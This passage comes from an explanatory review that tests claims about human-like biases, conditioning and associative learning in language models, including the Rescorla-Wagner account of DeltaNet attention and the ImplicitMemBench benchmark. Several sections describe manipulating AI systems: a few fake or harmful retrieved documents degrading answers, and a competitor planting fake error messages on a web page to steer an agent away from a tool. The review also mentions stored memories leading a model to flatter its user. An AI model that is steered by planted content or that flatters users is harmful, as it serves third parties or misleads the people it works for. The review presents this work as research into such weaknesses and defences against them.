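They then pushed the activity away from the direction associated with the shortcut, which lowered the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. But pushing it in random directions also lowered the share, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on having located a bias. For Qwen, the version aimed at judgement biases also lowered performance on 25 other tests by an average of 19 percentage points. These experiments fall far short of justifying the claim that a model has the same bias as a person.

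### Myths about psychology

In at least one comparison, models looked less biased than people. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 statements were true, such as "We only use 10% of our brains." The models endorsed 8% to 24% of them. The human figures, 63% and 51%, come from a 2024 study by Meinz and colleagues.

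This human baseline comes from a separate study, and the figure varies between studies. An earlier study of 829 people found that they believed 43% of the same myths. The models would do better than people by any of these figures, but how much better depends a lot on which one we use. A few of the "myths" are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatize people and cause harm, so endorsing them isn't always a sign of gullibility. The book that the myths come from, which debunks all of them, may also be in the models' training data.

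The bigger problem is that answering "false" to a familiar myth mainly shows knowledge. To test gullibility, we need to see whether a cue changes the answer. Koopman and Zuccon also tested this, and found that the models endorsed more myths when the user claimed to believe them and fewer when the user was sceptical. In another condition, they first gave the models a passage defending the myth, written by a language model.

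| Model | Myths endorsed, plain question | Myths endorsed after a supporting passage | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 65% | +43 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% | +17 |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 4% | −4 |

A short one-sided passage brought Gemini and Llama 3.3 up to the level of Meinz and colleagues' participants, who read no such passage. It might have moved the participants well above 65%, or they might have trusted their existing opinions and hardly moved. The title's claim about gullibility therefore goes beyond the evidence, which supports the narrower claim that these models knew more about psychology than the students did.

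### Who is speaking, and why

A model that gives less weight to a source with something to sell should be harder to sway. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this with tasks that psychologists had already used on people. In the first, a player estimated how many more blue than yellow circles an image contained, then saw a number from a partner with an easier image and could revise the estimate. The number was either the partner's advice or the partner's real answer, which the player saw in secret. Advice deserves less trust because it can be dishonest.

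GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved less towards advice than towards a secretly observed answer, as people had. But when the models reasoned in writing first, they moved more than 60% of the way in three out of four cases, compared with about 35% for people. This may be reasonable, because the models' first estimates were less accurate than people's, which gave them more reason to rely on a partner.

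The second task was about recommendations in finance, property and medicine. Wu and colleagues varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would earn from the recommendation. They compared the answers with those of people and with a mathematical model of an ideal listener. The ideal listener assumes that a speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \lambda R_{\text{listener}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{speaker}}$$

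Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. The ideal listener compares how likely such a speaker would be to recommend the product if it were good and if it were bad. A stranger who earns $1,000 from a sale would recommend it either way, so the recommendation is almost no evidence of quality. A close friend who earns nothing would probably recommend only a good product.

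Each of the four large non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, gave answers that correlated with people's at above 0.9. The correlations were lower for reasoning models, from 0.86 for o1 to 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less vigilant, but they limited these models to 750 tokens of output, which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

A high correlation shows that the models ranked the speakers much as people did, but the speakers could still have influenced the models more or less than they influenced people. If three speakers shift people's opinions by 5, 10 and 15 points and a model's by 15, 30 and 45, the correlation is 1, although the model is three times as susceptible. The result is therefore good evidence that the models take motives into account, but weak evidence about how easily a dishonest speaker could sway them.

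Wu and colleagues then used 300 real advertisements that YouTubers read out in their videos, with the product names removed. Three models rated how good the product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how trustworthy the channel was. The ideal listener predicted each model's product ratings from that model's own ratings of trust and gain. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was below 0.2 in every condition, and sometimes slightly negative.

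Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, though the highest was only 0.31. The models also came closer to the ideal when the advertisement was short. Both findings fit Wu and colleagues' explanation that the other material in an advertisement distracts the models from the speaker's motives.

However, part of the drop may come from the change of task. In the second task, speakers ranged from strangers to romantic partners and earned between $0 and $1,000. Every YouTuber in the third task had a sponsorship deal, so motives probably varied less and could explain less of the difference between ratings. The advertisements also described the products, which could reasonably affect the ratings. Wu and colleagues report no human group for this task, and people might also be far from the ideal listener.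 The low correlations therefore show that the models fall short of the ideal, but not that they do worse than people.

### Predicting a bias and having one

A model can also give a biased answer because it is describing what a person would do. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) asked models to predict people's choices. First, 1,648 people each chatted with a bot and then made a choice, such as one between job offers. Before choosing, some answered easy questions about their tastes, while others had to compare several items and remember the details.

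The demanding conversation made some framing effects much stronger. In a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the gap in choices between the two wordings was equivalent to about 10 percentage points after the easy conversation and 36 after the demanding one, assuming choices overall split about evenly. The preference for the status quo hardly changed. A human baseline for framing can therefore depend on what people were doing just before the test.

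Pilli and Nallur then gave language models the participants' demographic details and conversations, and asked them to respond as those participants. The GPT-4.1 models predicted people's choices better than GPT-5 did and reproduced the human biases more closely. GPT-5 is newer and generally more capable, so more capable models are not always better at imitating human error.

Some of the prompts told the models to act like a person highly susceptible to framing and status quo bias, so a biased answer could mean only that the model had followed the instruction. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-4.1 is more biased than GPT-5. A doctor can correctly predict that a patient will prefer "90% survive" to "10% die" without sharing the preference. GPT-5 may have predicted less well because it tends to choose more consistently and let this affect its predictions, or because it is worse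 at playing a role. Researchers could test this by asking each model for its own choice in one conversation and for a prediction about a person in another.

Pilli and Nallur point out that accuracy in predicting individuals' choices is also a poor measure of whether a model captures a bias. If 70% of people keep the current option, a model that always predicts that option is right 70% of the time. It would predict the same option even if the other one were current or neither was, so its predictions would not reflect what causes status quo bias.

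## What conditioning theory predicts about language models

A psychological theory can predict a language model's answers without describing how the model produces them, just as a model can predict people's biased choices without sharing the bias. Two recent lines of work apply the same equation from conditioning theory to language models. In one, the equation is identical to a calculation that some networks perform as they process input. In the other, researchers fitted a version of the equation to models' answers.

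### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from an event only to the extent that it surprises them. *How common is a common error term?* gives their rule as

$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta\,(\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

V is the strength of the association between a signal and an event, such as a metronome and food, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. λ is the greatest strength the event can support, usually 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. ΣV is the total strength of all the signals present on that trial. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α depends on the signal, so a louder metronome would have a higher α, and the learning rate β depends on the event.

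Suppose αβ is 0.3 and a metronome comes before food. The first pairing raises the metronome's strength from 0 to 0.30. The error is then 0.70, so the second pairing adds 0.21, and after eight pairings the strength is 0.942. Now a light comes on with the metronome, and food follows both. The metronome already predicts most of the food, which leaves an error of 0.058, so the light gains only 0.017 on the first joint trial. After eight joint trials, the light's strength is 0.029. It would have been 0.50 if the animal had never heard the metronome before the joint trials.

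This is blocking, and it depends on the sum in the equation. If each signal had its own prediction error, the light would gain strength as fast as it would alone. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes a more surprising prediction that also follows from the sum. If two signals each fully predict the food and then appear together, ΣV is 2, the error is −1, and both lose strength even though the food arrives every time. Rescorla found this effect in an experiment. The evidence for blocking in animals and people is less consistent, as the failed replications show.

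### Keys, values and queries

Language models relate each word to earlier ones through a calculation called attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. The key works like the label on a file, the value like the file's contents, and the query like a search request. In standard "softmax" attention, the model compares the current query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. It has to keep every key and value, so long texts take a lot of memory.

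Linear attention is cheaper because it merges all the keys and values into one table of fixed size, S. For each token with key k and value v, the model adds their product to the table:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} + k^{\top}v$$

To retrieve something, it multiplies the query by the table.

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, treats the key as the signal (CS), the value as the event (US), and the query as the test signal an experimenter presents to see the response. The table then holds the association strengths. Plain linear attention adds the same amount for every pairing, no matter how well the table already predicts the value. It therefore matches an older theory in which things become associated simply by occurring together.

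A variant called DeltaNet first looks up what the table predicts for the key, and then writes only the difference between that and the actual value:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} + \beta\,k^{\top}(v - kS_{\text{old}})$$

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The value v corresponds to λ, the prediction kS to ΣV, and DeltaNet's β to the product αβ. The match is inexact only in the learning rate, which DeltaNet computes from each token and Rescorla and Wagner hold constant.

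Only the table changes as the model reads, and it starts empty with each new text. A model with fixed weights can therefore contain a learning rule.

| Kind of attention | Matching theory of learning | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Simple co-occurrence | None |
| Linear attention with decay | Co-occurrence with forgetting | None |
| DeltaNet | Rescorla-Wagner | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | Rescorla-Wagner only when its forgetting is off | Yes, but it weakens over joint trials |
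| Softmax attention | None | None in tests |

Qiao measures blocking with an index that compares the second signal's strength with its strength in a control condition, where the first signal was never trained. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the two, and it follows from the rule in a few steps. Let α now stand for the whole learning rate. Each pairing of the first signal with the event removes a fraction α of the remaining prediction error, so after p pairings the error is (1 − α)^p. Learning about the second signal starts from that error instead of from 1, and every later change is proportional to the starting error. The second signal therefore ends up with (1 − α)^p times its control strength, however many joint trials there are:

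$$\text{blocking index} = 1-(1-\alpha)^p$$

With a rate of 0.3 and eight pairings, the index is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 0.942. The light in the example has the same index, about 0.94, since 0.029 is about 6% of 0.50. In plain linear attention, the second signal gains equally in both conditions, so the index is 0.

Forgetting changes the result a lot. If Gated DeltaNet keeps 90% of its table at each step, the index is 0.71 after one joint trial and 0.16 after sixteen. Gated DeltaNet is the more important version in practice because Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses it alongside softmax attention.

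### Blocking in trained networks

These results assume idealized signals whose keys don't overlap. To test whether they hold after training, Qiao trained small networks with one or two attention layers to memorize lists of 4 to 16 random pairs. The pairs were made up of numbers, not words, and the training included no conditioning experiments.

The main test of blocking combined the second signal with another that the network had learned to associate with a different event. If blocking has left the second signal weak, the added signal should dominate the output. On this measure, blocking was 0.259 for DeltaNet, 0.020 for linear attention and 0.006 for softmax attention. The measure uses a different scale from the formula, so 0.259 shouldn't be compared with the formula's 0.942. Blocking can be fairly compared with the formula inside DeltaNet's attention units, where it averaged 0.47, about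 half of what the formula gives at the rates the networks had learned. It fell short mainly because the key for two signals shown together was not simply the sum of their separate keys.

The formula did better at predicting how blocking grows with the number of initial pairings. Based on the learning rates inside the trained DeltaNet networks, it predicted that blocking after one and two pairings would be 70% and 91% of its level after four. The measured figures were 66% and 90%. This is good evidence that the rule describes what the networks do, because the learning rates were not derived from the blocking results.

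Softmax attention shows no blocking because it stores the joint trials unchanged. When the second signal appears alone, its query matches those trials, which all contain the event whether or not the first signal had already predicted it.

Qiao also paired a signal with one event five times and then with another event five times. DeltaNet kept 6.5% of the first association, whereas linear attention kept 68.9% and softmax attention 67.6%. So if a prompt gives a meeting's date and later corrects it, a DeltaNet layer should mostly overwrite the old date, while a softmax layer might blend the two. But softmax attention doesn't have to blend them. In a separate task where every pairing changed partway through, it scored 1.000 on recall, compared with 0.964 for DeltaNet. Presumably softmax attention can learn to favour later information when its training rewards this.

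### Renewal when the context returns

To test renewal, Qiao used context tokens in place of an animal's surroundings. One context was present during learning, another during extinction, and the first again during the test. Softmax attention showed strong renewal, with the response rising by 38.8% in one-layer networks and 43.8% in two-layer ones. This again happens because softmax attention keeps everything. A query that includes the first context best matches the tokens from the learning stage, which still contain the event.

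Of the 21 trained networks with an error-correcting rule such as DeltaNet's, 18 showed no such renewal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them may have lost little of their response during extinction and so had little to renew. After eight presentations of the signal without the event, one-layer DeltaNet had lost only 13.9% of its response, although the algebra for idealized signals predicts a loss of 97%. It lost 9.3% even when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. The three networks that showed renewal were among those with the strongest extinction.

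*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) shows that the Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce renewal if the surroundings count as a signal. Extinction then undoes only part of the original learning. Suppose a metronome with a strength of 1 sounds repeatedly without food in a new room with a strength of 0. Both lose strength, and if they do so at the same rate, the metronome falls to 0.5 and the room to −0.5, which adds up to no response. Back in the old room, the metronome still has a strength of 0.5, so half the response returns.

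Qiao's measure deliberately excludes this kind of renewal by counting only what remains after subtracting the separate effects of signal and context. Animals also show some of the renewal that the measure does count. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which two signals each underwent extinction in a different place. Testing each signal in the other's place produced more fear, although both places had become equally safe. The basic rule can't explain this without an extra feature for each combination of signal and place.

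Softmax attention therefore resembles animals in renewal but not in blocking, and DeltaNet is roughly the reverse. Standard language models use softmax attention, so the exact match between DeltaNet and Rescorla-Wagner doesn't carry over to them. They might still show blocking, because a large model has many layers and was trained on a lot of text about causes, so it could infer that a second food probably didn't cause an allergic reaction. Behavioural tests can check for blocking, but finding it would not mean that attention follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Models that mix the two kinds of attention are even harder to predict, and Qiao has not tested any at full scale.

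### A small share of unusual text

The other line of work uses the equation much more loosely. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents, some of which contain fake news, hate speech, private data or false statements. Adding one piece of fake news to twenty accurate pieces lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%. Wang and colleagues concluded that rare content in a prompt influences models too much, and they adapted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to describe this.

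*Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect "associative amplification" and extends it to helpful text. In one example, a few passages of non-standard Swahili, less than 5% of the prompt, helped a model understand Kenyan users' health concerns. In another, harmful documents had a large effect even though they often made up less than 3% of the retrieved material. Zhang and colleagues describe the link to conditioning as an analogy and acknowledge that nobody has a full computational model of it.

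A small share of the text can reasonably have a large effect, because it may contain most of the relevant evidence. The Swahili passages may have been the only part of the prompt that showed how these users write, in which case a good reader would rely on them heavily.

The analogy also gets the rule wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that new or rare signals have an unusually high α and produce a large prediction error. But α is a constant in the standard rule, and the error depends on how surprising the event is, not on how new the signal is. In blocking, for example, a new signal gains almost no associative strength.

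One could instead treat a false document as a surprising event. Suppose 19 documents support one answer and one supports another, and each counts as a trial with the same signal and a learning rate of 0.3. The odd document then determines 30% of the result if it comes last, but only 0.8% if ten others follow it. Averaged over all twenty positions, its influence is almost exactly 5%, the same as its share of the documents. Wang and colleagues rotated the documents through every position to remove effects of order. Under these assumptions, the standard rule predicts no outsized influence in their experiment.

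### How Wang and colleagues fitted their curve

In their version of the rule, Vᵢ is the probability that the model bases its answer on text of type i, such as false documents. They add a coefficient γ that sets how much the other types count:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\beta\Big(\lambda - V_i - \gamma\sum_{j\neq i}V_j\Big)$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, so the bracket simplifies to (1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ). They mistakenly print a division by 1 − γ instead of a multiplication. This doesn't change the curve's shape, because the whole factor is a constant that they estimate from data. But γ is 1 in the original rule, which makes the correct expression zero, so that rule predicts no change. The adapted rule predicts a change only because it weakens the shared prediction error, which is the part of the original rule that produces blocking.

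To fit the curve, the researchers first measured how often a model's answer followed one type of text as that text's share of the prompt increased. They then sampled the same behaviour with a separate set of prompts, estimated the coefficients from those samples by regression, and compared the fitted curve with the model's answers. The close agreement shows that the formula can describe the data, but the coefficients came from the same model doing the same task.

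Many other formulas could describe such data as well. The adapted rule says that each additional document closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. An alternative with no learning in it is a weighted average in which each false document simply counts five times as much as an accurate one. In an invented example with 20 documents, the two are nearly indistinguishable:

| False documents out of 20 | Influence if each closes 18% of the gap | Influence if each counts five times |
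|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 21% |
| 2 | 33% | 36% |
| 5 | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 86% | 83% |
| 15 | 95% | 94% |
| 20 | 98% | 100% |

The two curves never differ by more than 3 percentage points, so they would be hard to distinguish in a noisy experiment. The weighted average is also closer to what softmax attention does.

Wang and colleagues' results only partly fit their curve. If influence follows that curve, the first bad document should do the most harm, and each later one should do less than the one before. They tested three small open models on retrieved documents and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming task with faulty code, and scored answer quality out of 100.

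| Share of bad material | Qwen2 | Phi-2 | Llama 3.2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 100 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 90 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 65 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 52.5 | 66.0 | 38 |

The first bad document clearly harmed all four models. Qwen2 and Llama 3.2 also roughly follow the predicted shape, in which the changes become smaller. But Phi-2 lost far more between 50% and 95% than between 5% and 50%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost slightly more.

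RW-Steering, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, works much better than the theory behind it. They fine-tuned models to judge each document before answering, and added training examples in which only a few documents were bad. Qwen2 then scored between 74 and 79 at every level of contamination, including 76.2 at 95%. The training used ordinary next-token prediction and did not involve the Rescorla-Wagner equation. Anyone who had noticed how much harm one bad document does could have chosen the same examples, so this success is not evidence for the equation.

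### When a fitted rule explains something

A learning rule can apply to a language model with fixed weights, as it does in DeltaNet. But V in DeltaNet is a table that the network stores and updates as it reads, whereas V in Wang and colleagues' version is a probability calculated from answers to separate prompts, with nothing carried over from one prompt to the next.

Even when a model learns within a prompt, a good fit to the Rescorla-Wagner equation may not show how it learns. For example, a running average is the same as a Rescorla-Wagner update with a learning rate of 1/n on the nth trial. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) shows that, in one task, a learner that follows Bayes' rule makes the same estimates as a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a falling learning rate. Softmax attention takes a plain average when all the keys are identical, so the equation could fit it perfectly when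 a single signal is repeated, even though softmax attention shows no blocking.

This limits what researchers can learn from games in which a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of reward. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fitted a Rescorla-Wagner rule to such choices and presented it as a mechanistic explanation. The fitted version updates only the chosen option, using that option's own prediction error. It doesn't sum over several signals, so the fit can't show whether signals compete. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) compared two versions of the rule, one of which allows different learning rates for outcomes that are better or worse than expected. This is more informative because it can at least show which version describes the choices better.

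A fitted rule explains more if it predicts the result of a different experiment without being refitted, as Qiao's formula did for the growth of blocking. Rival rules must make different predictions for that experiment. Ordinary blocking is not ideal because other theories predict it too. *PALMS* (2026), which introduces software for simulating conditioning, runs the same blocking experiment with Rescorla-Wagner and with a rival model based on Nicholas Mackintosh's theory of attention.

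Backward blocking distinguishes some of the competing learning rules better. The light and the metronome first appear together before food, and then the metronome appears alone before food. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the light keeps its strength of 0.50 because it is absent from the later trials. MesaNet, a network that recalculates the best overall fit to everything it has read, lowers the light's strength to almost zero. Both correct errors and would show ordinary blocking, so only the second stage distinguishes them.

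The most direct evidence comes from inside the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) looked for internal features that rise and fall with the prediction errors of a simulated learner doing the same task. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of neurons that track whether the latest paragraph of a model's reasoning has made a correct answer more or less likely. Such signals would fit an error-correcting learner, but finding them doesn't establish that a model updates its associations by the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

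Experimenters can also change the cue and measure the effect on one component. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studied attention units that copy earlier text. If A was followed by B earlier in the prompt and A appears again, these units push the model towards B. Replacing the first A with something else reduced their contribution to B to between 7% and 26% of its original level. This showed, without a learning curve, that most of their effect depended on the pairing of A with B.

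## Experiments that try to condition language models

In *ImplicitMemBench*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 language models could acquire a conditioned response. Their benchmark has 300 short items, 100 each for classical conditioning, priming, and procedural memory (the ability to pick up a routine from a few examples).

### One item from start to finish

In the published conditioning example, a user asks an assistant three times for a web address that uses http, an older protocol that sends data unencrypted. Each time the assistant complies, and a system message warns that the protocol is insecure. The user then asks for an address with https, the encrypted version, and the system reports success. Two unrelated questions follow, about the capital of France and how to cook spaghetti. Finally, the user asks for a URL for "my website", and the tested model answers. Another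 model, GPT-4o-mini, grades this answer as correct if it uses https or if it warns against http and proposes https. Later corrections don't count.

The request for http is meant to be the signal (CS), the warning is the significant event (US), and avoiding http is the conditioned response. But the final request doesn't mention http, so the signal is missing from the test. A recent model would probably write https anyway, because most websites use it. The model can therefore pass without learning anything from the warnings.

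The instructions that Qin and colleagues used to generate items contain a better example. A user asks three times to "run diagnostics", and each time the assistant uses the tool analyzer_v1, which returns an error. The user then asks for the system status, and the same tool works. After two unrelated questions, the user asks for diagnostics again. Here the signal does return, and the only apparent reason to avoid analyzer_v1 is that it failed earlier. The sample conversation never mentions the alternative tool named in the answer key, but the judge also accepts a warning or a clarifying question.

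Both examples are closer to instrumental conditioning, in which the outcome depends on what the learner does. Pavlov's dogs received food after the metronome no matter what they did, but the assistant gets an error because it chose a particular tool, and could avoid the error by choosing another.

### What the 17 models scored

| Model | Conditioning | Procedural memory | Priming influence (0–100) |
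|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.7% | 76.3% | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.0% | 75.7% | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.0% | 75.3% | 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.7% | 51.7% | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.3% | 74.3% | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 61.7% | 45.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.7% | 76.7% | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 50.7% | 44.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest conditioning score of the 17 models and Qwen2.5-7B the lowest. With 100 items, the standard error of each score is about 5 percentage points, so DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is too large to be. Opus had the best procedural score, so its low conditioning score doesn't mean that it ignores what it reads in a conversation. All these models are well behind the leading ones of December 2026.

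Qin and colleagues also report an average of 17.6% on inhibition tasks, which require holding back a usual response, and 75.0% on preference tasks, which require choosing one option over another. They conclude that models learn well from positive reinforcement and poorly from negative reinforcement. But the http example, which they call a protocol preference task, teaches the preference with three warnings and one success, so the two groups of tasks don't clearly differ in the kind of feedback they use.

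The gap may instead reflect how models respond without any learning. Qwen3-8B scored 93% on protocol preference, where the usual response is already correct. Models averaged 4% on jargon avoidance, where they have to give up their usual style. If models would pass 70% of the preference tasks and 2% of the inhibition tasks without the earlier conversation, then the conversation would have added 5 percentage points in the preference tasks and about 16 in the inhibition tasks, even though the raw scores are higher in the preference tasks. Qin and colleagues could check this by running each final request by itself, but they report no such control for conditioning.

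The tasks on brevity need this control most. In these tasks, a user complains about unwanted extra information, and the model should learn to answer briefly. The editing instructions require hints in the conversation about when to be brief, and a cue in the final request, such as "short answer only". Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on brevity, but any model that obeys the final request could do the same.

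### Five students with perfect scores

The human baseline comes from five doctoral students in computer science, who each completed all 300 items. Two other doctoral students marked their answers, agreed every time, and gave all five participants 100% on all three kinds of learning.

The result shows that attentive experts can pass the conditioning items, but not that people acquire the responses automatically. Computer science students already know to use https, and somebody who works through a hundred conversations with the same structure will soon realize that the last request tests what happened at the start. A model that gets each item in a new conversation can't learn this pattern.

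Priming items have no correct answers, and Qin and colleagues say that the priming score measures the degree of influence, not accuracy. In one item, the model reads a vivid paragraph about a volcanic eruption and a technical note about colour calibration, and then suggests three names for a data compression library. In the control version, a dry description of a library classification system replaces the volcano paragraph. GPT-4o-mini compares the two sets of names and estimates from 0 to 100 how much the volcano paragraph influenced them.

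The judge's highest band, for a complete thematic transformation, ends at 95, so the students' 100% can't be on the same scale as the models' scores of 43 to 52, most of which fall in the band for strong influence. Even if a person could score 100, it would mean that every name they suggested evoked lava and ash, which wouldn't suit a compression library. Qin and colleagues found that models with higher priming scores also broke more of the task's rules (r = 0.63).

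The benchmark's overall score is the average of its three parts, so this affects its main result, that no model exceeds 66% overall while people score 100%. Without the priming part, DeepSeek-R1's average rises from 65.3% to 73.0%.

### Reflex or remembered feedback

Qin and colleagues want to measure behaviour that has become automatic and needs no deliberate recall. But the warnings stay in the prompt, so a model can consult them when it answers. The six models with the highest conditioning scores can all reason in writing before they answer, which suggests that working out the rule helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro can also do this but scored only 47.3%, so reasoning is at most part of the explanation.

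In another, more informative experiment, Qin and colleagues gave two models a stored note stating the exact pairing of signal and outcome. Qwen2.5-7B's conditioning score rose from 35.7% to 76.0%, higher than any of the 17 models scored without a note, while DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed (69.7% to 70.0%). Because such notes and other memory tools had mixed effects across the three kinds of learning, Qin and colleagues conclude that implicit memory is more than storage and retrieval. However, Qwen2.5-7B's result suggests that on the conditioning items it mainly lacked an explicit statement of the rule.

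Conditioning people and telling them a rule can produce the same response in some circumstances but not in others. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face. One group received shocks after seeing the face, another watched somebody else receive them, and a third was only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups responded equally when they could see the face, but when it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only been told no longer responded. This result is in some tension with the reviews that found little good evidence of conditioning without awareness, but those reviews concern whether people notice the pairing during learning, while Olsson and Phelps hid the face afterwards.

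ImplicitMemBench has no equivalent of the hidden face. A simpler test would replace the conversation with one sentence stating that analyzer_v1 fails whenever a user asks for diagnostics. If a model then avoided the tool just as often, there would be no reason to say the repeated pairings had conditioned it.

Failures are ambiguous too. The conversation shows the assistant responding to "run diagnostics" with analyzer_v1 three times, and language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. A model that uses analyzer_v1 again may have ignored the errors, or it may have learned to copy the assistant. In the second case, the conversation strongly influenced the model, but the benchmark counts this as a failure to learn.

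### When a high score is bad news

Qin and colleagues count a conditioned response as a success, whereas researchers who study manipulation usually count it as a failure. An agent that abandons a tool after three error messages saves its user time if the errors are real. If a competitor planted the errors on a web page to make the agent switch tools, the same response helps the competitor. A model with a conditioning score of 70% could therefore be quick to learn from its mistakes or easy to steer.

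The same disagreement affects other tests of what a model does with earlier text. Wang and colleagues treat the large influence of a few bad documents as a fault and train models to resist it. *PersistBench* (2026) tests assistants that store facts about a user. It counts a failure when a stored memory inappropriately affects an unrelated answer or makes the model flatter the user and, on separate items, when the model doesn't fully use a relevant memory. A model therefore can't do well on both kinds of item by using every memory or by ignoring them all.

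### Controls that would separate the two

A conditioning test could make the same distinction by varying how the signal relates to the errors. In this invented example, two models get the same final request to run diagnostics after different conversations. The figures show how often each model avoids analyzer_v1.

| Earlier conversation | Careful model | Jumpy model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
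| The tool fails on diagnostics and works on other requests | 80% | 80% |
| The tool works on diagnostics and fails on other requests | 5% | 60% |
| The tool fails on diagnostics four times, then works eight times | 15% | 75% |

Both models would score 80% on ImplicitMemBench, which tests only the condition in the second row. The third row is an unpaired control, in which the signal and the errors both occur but never together. The careful model still uses the tool for diagnostics there, while the jumpy model avoids it just because errors occurred somewhere in the conversation. Of the jumpy model's 75 percentage points of susceptibility, 55 are unrelated to the pairing.

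The fourth row tests extinction. No single extinction rate is correct, but a model that averages everything it has read is a useful reference. In Qiao's analysis, softmax attention that averages its stored trials loses half its response after equal numbers of trials with and without the event. A model that still avoids the tool 75% of the time after twice as many successes as failures gives the old errors more weight than averaging would.

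A test also needs irrelevant signals. Psychologists who study how people judge causes measure the relation between a signal and an outcome by

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{signal}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no signal})$$

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) uses cases where ΔP is zero, meaning the outcome is equally likely with and without the supposed cause. The paper's 2024 version describes 20 to 100 such trials to a model in words and asks it for a rating from 0 to 100. In the diagnostics example, ΔP is 1, but only one trial lacks the signal, so a model has little evidence that the signal matters.

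If analyzer_v1 fails on half of all requests in a version where ΔP is zero, avoiding it altogether is sensible. The experimenter should therefore measure whether a model avoids it more often for diagnostics than for other requests, because a model that does so has learned a relation that doesn't exist.

Even together, these controls can't show whether a model checks who is reporting the errors. An experimenter could test this by keeping the pairings the same and having the error messages come from the system in one version and from an unknown website in the other.

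### Repeated pairs in six open models

Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, studied a simpler association, between two tokens with no good or bad outcome attached. They repeatedly showed six small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the same pair of tokens, then gave the first token alone and checked whether the model predicted the second. All six models reached 90 to 100% accuracy. Accuracy later began to decline in two of them, after 40 repetitions in Llama 2 7B and after 3,000 in Mistral 7B, although the text still fit within their context windows.

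The high accuracy is weak evidence of an association between the two tokens, because each sequence contained only one pair. After "x y x y x", a model can predict y by continuing the alternation. Several pairs in random order would be a better test, since the model would have to use the first token of each pair to predict the second.

The experiment's main purpose was to find out how learning changes a model's internal activity. Kolling and colleagues measured how similar this activity was for the two tokens in each pair. Once accuracy had levelled off, moderately similar pairs had become less similar, dissimilar pairs had become more similar, and very similar pairs had hardly changed. This U-shaped pattern fits a theory of human memory called the non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis. It also resembles a brain-imaging result by Wammes and colleagues, who found that activity for moderately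 similar pictures became more distinct in one part of the hippocampus but not in others.

The resemblance weakened when Kolling and colleagues also accounted for how similar the second token was to the rest of the vocabulary. Very similar pairs became less similar if the second token had many close competitors and changed little if it had few. So one end of the U was partly an average of different effects, and the curve's shape depends on the choice of tokens. The model's internal activity for a token also depends on all the text before it, so repetition alone might change the similarity. Presenting the same two tokens equally often in random order would show how much of the change comes from the pairing.

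### Conditioning through training

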